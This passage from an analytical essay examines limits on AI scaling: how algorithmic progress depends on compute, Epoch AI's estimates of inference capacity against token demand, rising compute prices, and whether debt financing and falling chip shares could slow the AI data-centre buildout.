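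Algorithmic progress might slow along with compute growth, because researchers need chips to test which ideas work at a large scale. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* projects that the historical rate will continue, but only if compute and data keep growing as before. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* guessed, with low confidence, that if developers stopped adding chips and staff, the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve. Researchers would have time to make better use of their existing chips, so a slowdown in compute around 2029 might not be obvious in AI's abilities until 2031 or 2032.

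Whitfill and colleagues assume this dependence in their model, so their forecast cannot test it. When they added human researchers as a second input, halving compute growth cut time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But they explicitly exclude a case in which AI systems improve algorithms so quickly that progress accelerates without more chips. If AI systems can replace large experiments with better ideas, the forecast delays are much too long.

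### Is a compute crunch coming?

Demand for running models may outgrow chip supply even faster than demand for training does. In Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026), Emberson and Sevilla estimated both the demand for running models and the chip supply. They imagined all of the world's GB200s and GB300s running Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, with each user receiving at least 35 tokens per second. At the end of 2025, there were about 3.4 million of these GPUs, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power.

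Take one rack of 72 GB200s serving requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. With *B* users at once, the times to complete a batch are:

arithmetic: 1.5 × *B* milliseconds

moving data from memory: 869 + 0.5 × *B* milliseconds

Memory access and arithmetic can overlap, so whichever takes longer determines the speed. Memory is the limit up to about 870 users. Beyond that, arithmetic is the limit, and adding users only slows everyone down.

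Emberson and Sevilla then allowed for speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together. They compared their predictions with 111 InferenceX runs of the similar Kimi K2.5. The best fit had chips reaching 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their memory bandwidth, which reduced the estimate for a rack from about 640,000 to 400,000 tokens per second. The results for all the racks depend heavily on the length of the request:

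| Input tokens per 1,000 output tokens | World output (tokens per second) |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million |

They estimate that this capacity is growing 3.4-fold a year, while token use at Google and worldwide has been growing about tenfold.

Current traffic alone does not imply an immediate shortage. The world was processing about 5 billion input and output tokens per second. With eight input tokens for each output token, about 560 million of those were output tokens, or 3% of capacity for short requests. At the estimated growth rates, demand would reach capacity in a little over three years.

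Coding agents could bring a shortage much sooner. Emberson and Sevilla calculated the demand if every software engineer who uses AI daily used as many tokens as staff at Meta, or as many as Apple reportedly allows some engineers. It would be 200 million to 4 billion output tokens per second. The top of that range is eight times the capacity for the longest requests. But Apple's figure is a spending limit, not actual use, and few engineers elsewhere may want that much.

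Emberson and Sevilla expect a crunch to raise the price of using large models. Everyday users would switch to smaller ones, and companies would reserve the largest for valuable work such as coding. Users would not necessarily get worse answers, because small models are improving quickly. Nesov estimates that the largest models would grow from 10 trillion parameters in 2026 to 240 trillion in 2028, and that their price per million input tokens might rise from $10 to $33.

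Signs of scarcity were already visible in 2026. Anthropic reduced usage limits at busy times. Google was reportedly paying SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 GB200s and GB300s, or about $11 per GPU-hour, roughly twice the usual short-term rate. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the cost of computing was falling but use was rising faster, so total spending kept increasing.

*Why compute might get 10x more expensive* argues that compute prices could rise much further. If one H100 could do the work of a human software engineer, it might rent for over $250,000 a year, 15 times the current rate. This assumes that adding millions of AI engineers would not lower the value of each one's work. The post acknowledges that past predictions of scarcity have often failed because people found ways to use less.

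Epoch AI's newer estimate, that agentic capacity grows 4.6-fold a year, makes the crunch less severe, but this is still less than half the tenfold growth in token use. The forecast is weakest on demand, because the token counts mix small and large models and growth would slow if higher prices put customers off.

### Could money run out first?

If developers and cloud companies cannot raise enough money, funding will limit AI scaling instead of chip production. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argued in August that this was unlikely in the near term. Its main evidence is almost $50 billion of debt for Anthropic's data centres and chips, part of a plan that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion.

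About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for TPUs. A separate company borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom has promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of that $30 billion. They wanted 8.5% on the other $4.5 billion, which Broadcom doesn't back and which is repaid last. Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of IT power, and Google has promised to cover part of the losses if the company renting them defaults.

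The deals are clearer evidence that lenders trusted Broadcom and Google than that they trusted Anthropic. By late November, investors were less confident in both guarantors. Broadcom's shares were 41% below their 2026 high, and those of Alphabet, Google's parent company, were about 35% below their midyear level, according to CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026). The Philadelphia index of chip shares had fallen more than 43% from its June record. Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout* reports that the cost of insuring the debts of Alphabet, Oracle, SpaceX and the cloud company CoreWeave had reached record levels.

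Falling share prices are weak evidence that the buildout is slowing. Chip shares fell in October even as TSMC reported record profits and strong demand for AI chips, according to Hindustan Times' *US chip stocks fall* (2026). Inflation, proposed tariffs and the US midterm elections also worried investors. Dell's shares fell on 25 November although it had just raised its sales forecast for the third time that year. Anthropic had completed a record-breaking stock market debut the week before, though its shares soon fell below the offering price.

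Borrowing costs are better evidence, because they directly affect what companies can afford to build. The yield on CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 reached almost 18%. At that rate, a new $10 billion loan would cost about $1.8 billion a year in interest, compared with $850 million at 8.5%. But CoreWeave is an extreme case, and larger cloud companies can still fund much of their spending from profits.

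Orders already under contract will also delay the effect of any financing squeeze. If spending growth fell from 70% to 20% a year, annual growth in computing power sold would eventually fall from 2.5-fold to about 1.8-fold. Before sales figures showed the slowdown, cancelled orders and falling GPU rental prices would be signs that financing had replaced chip supply as the limit.
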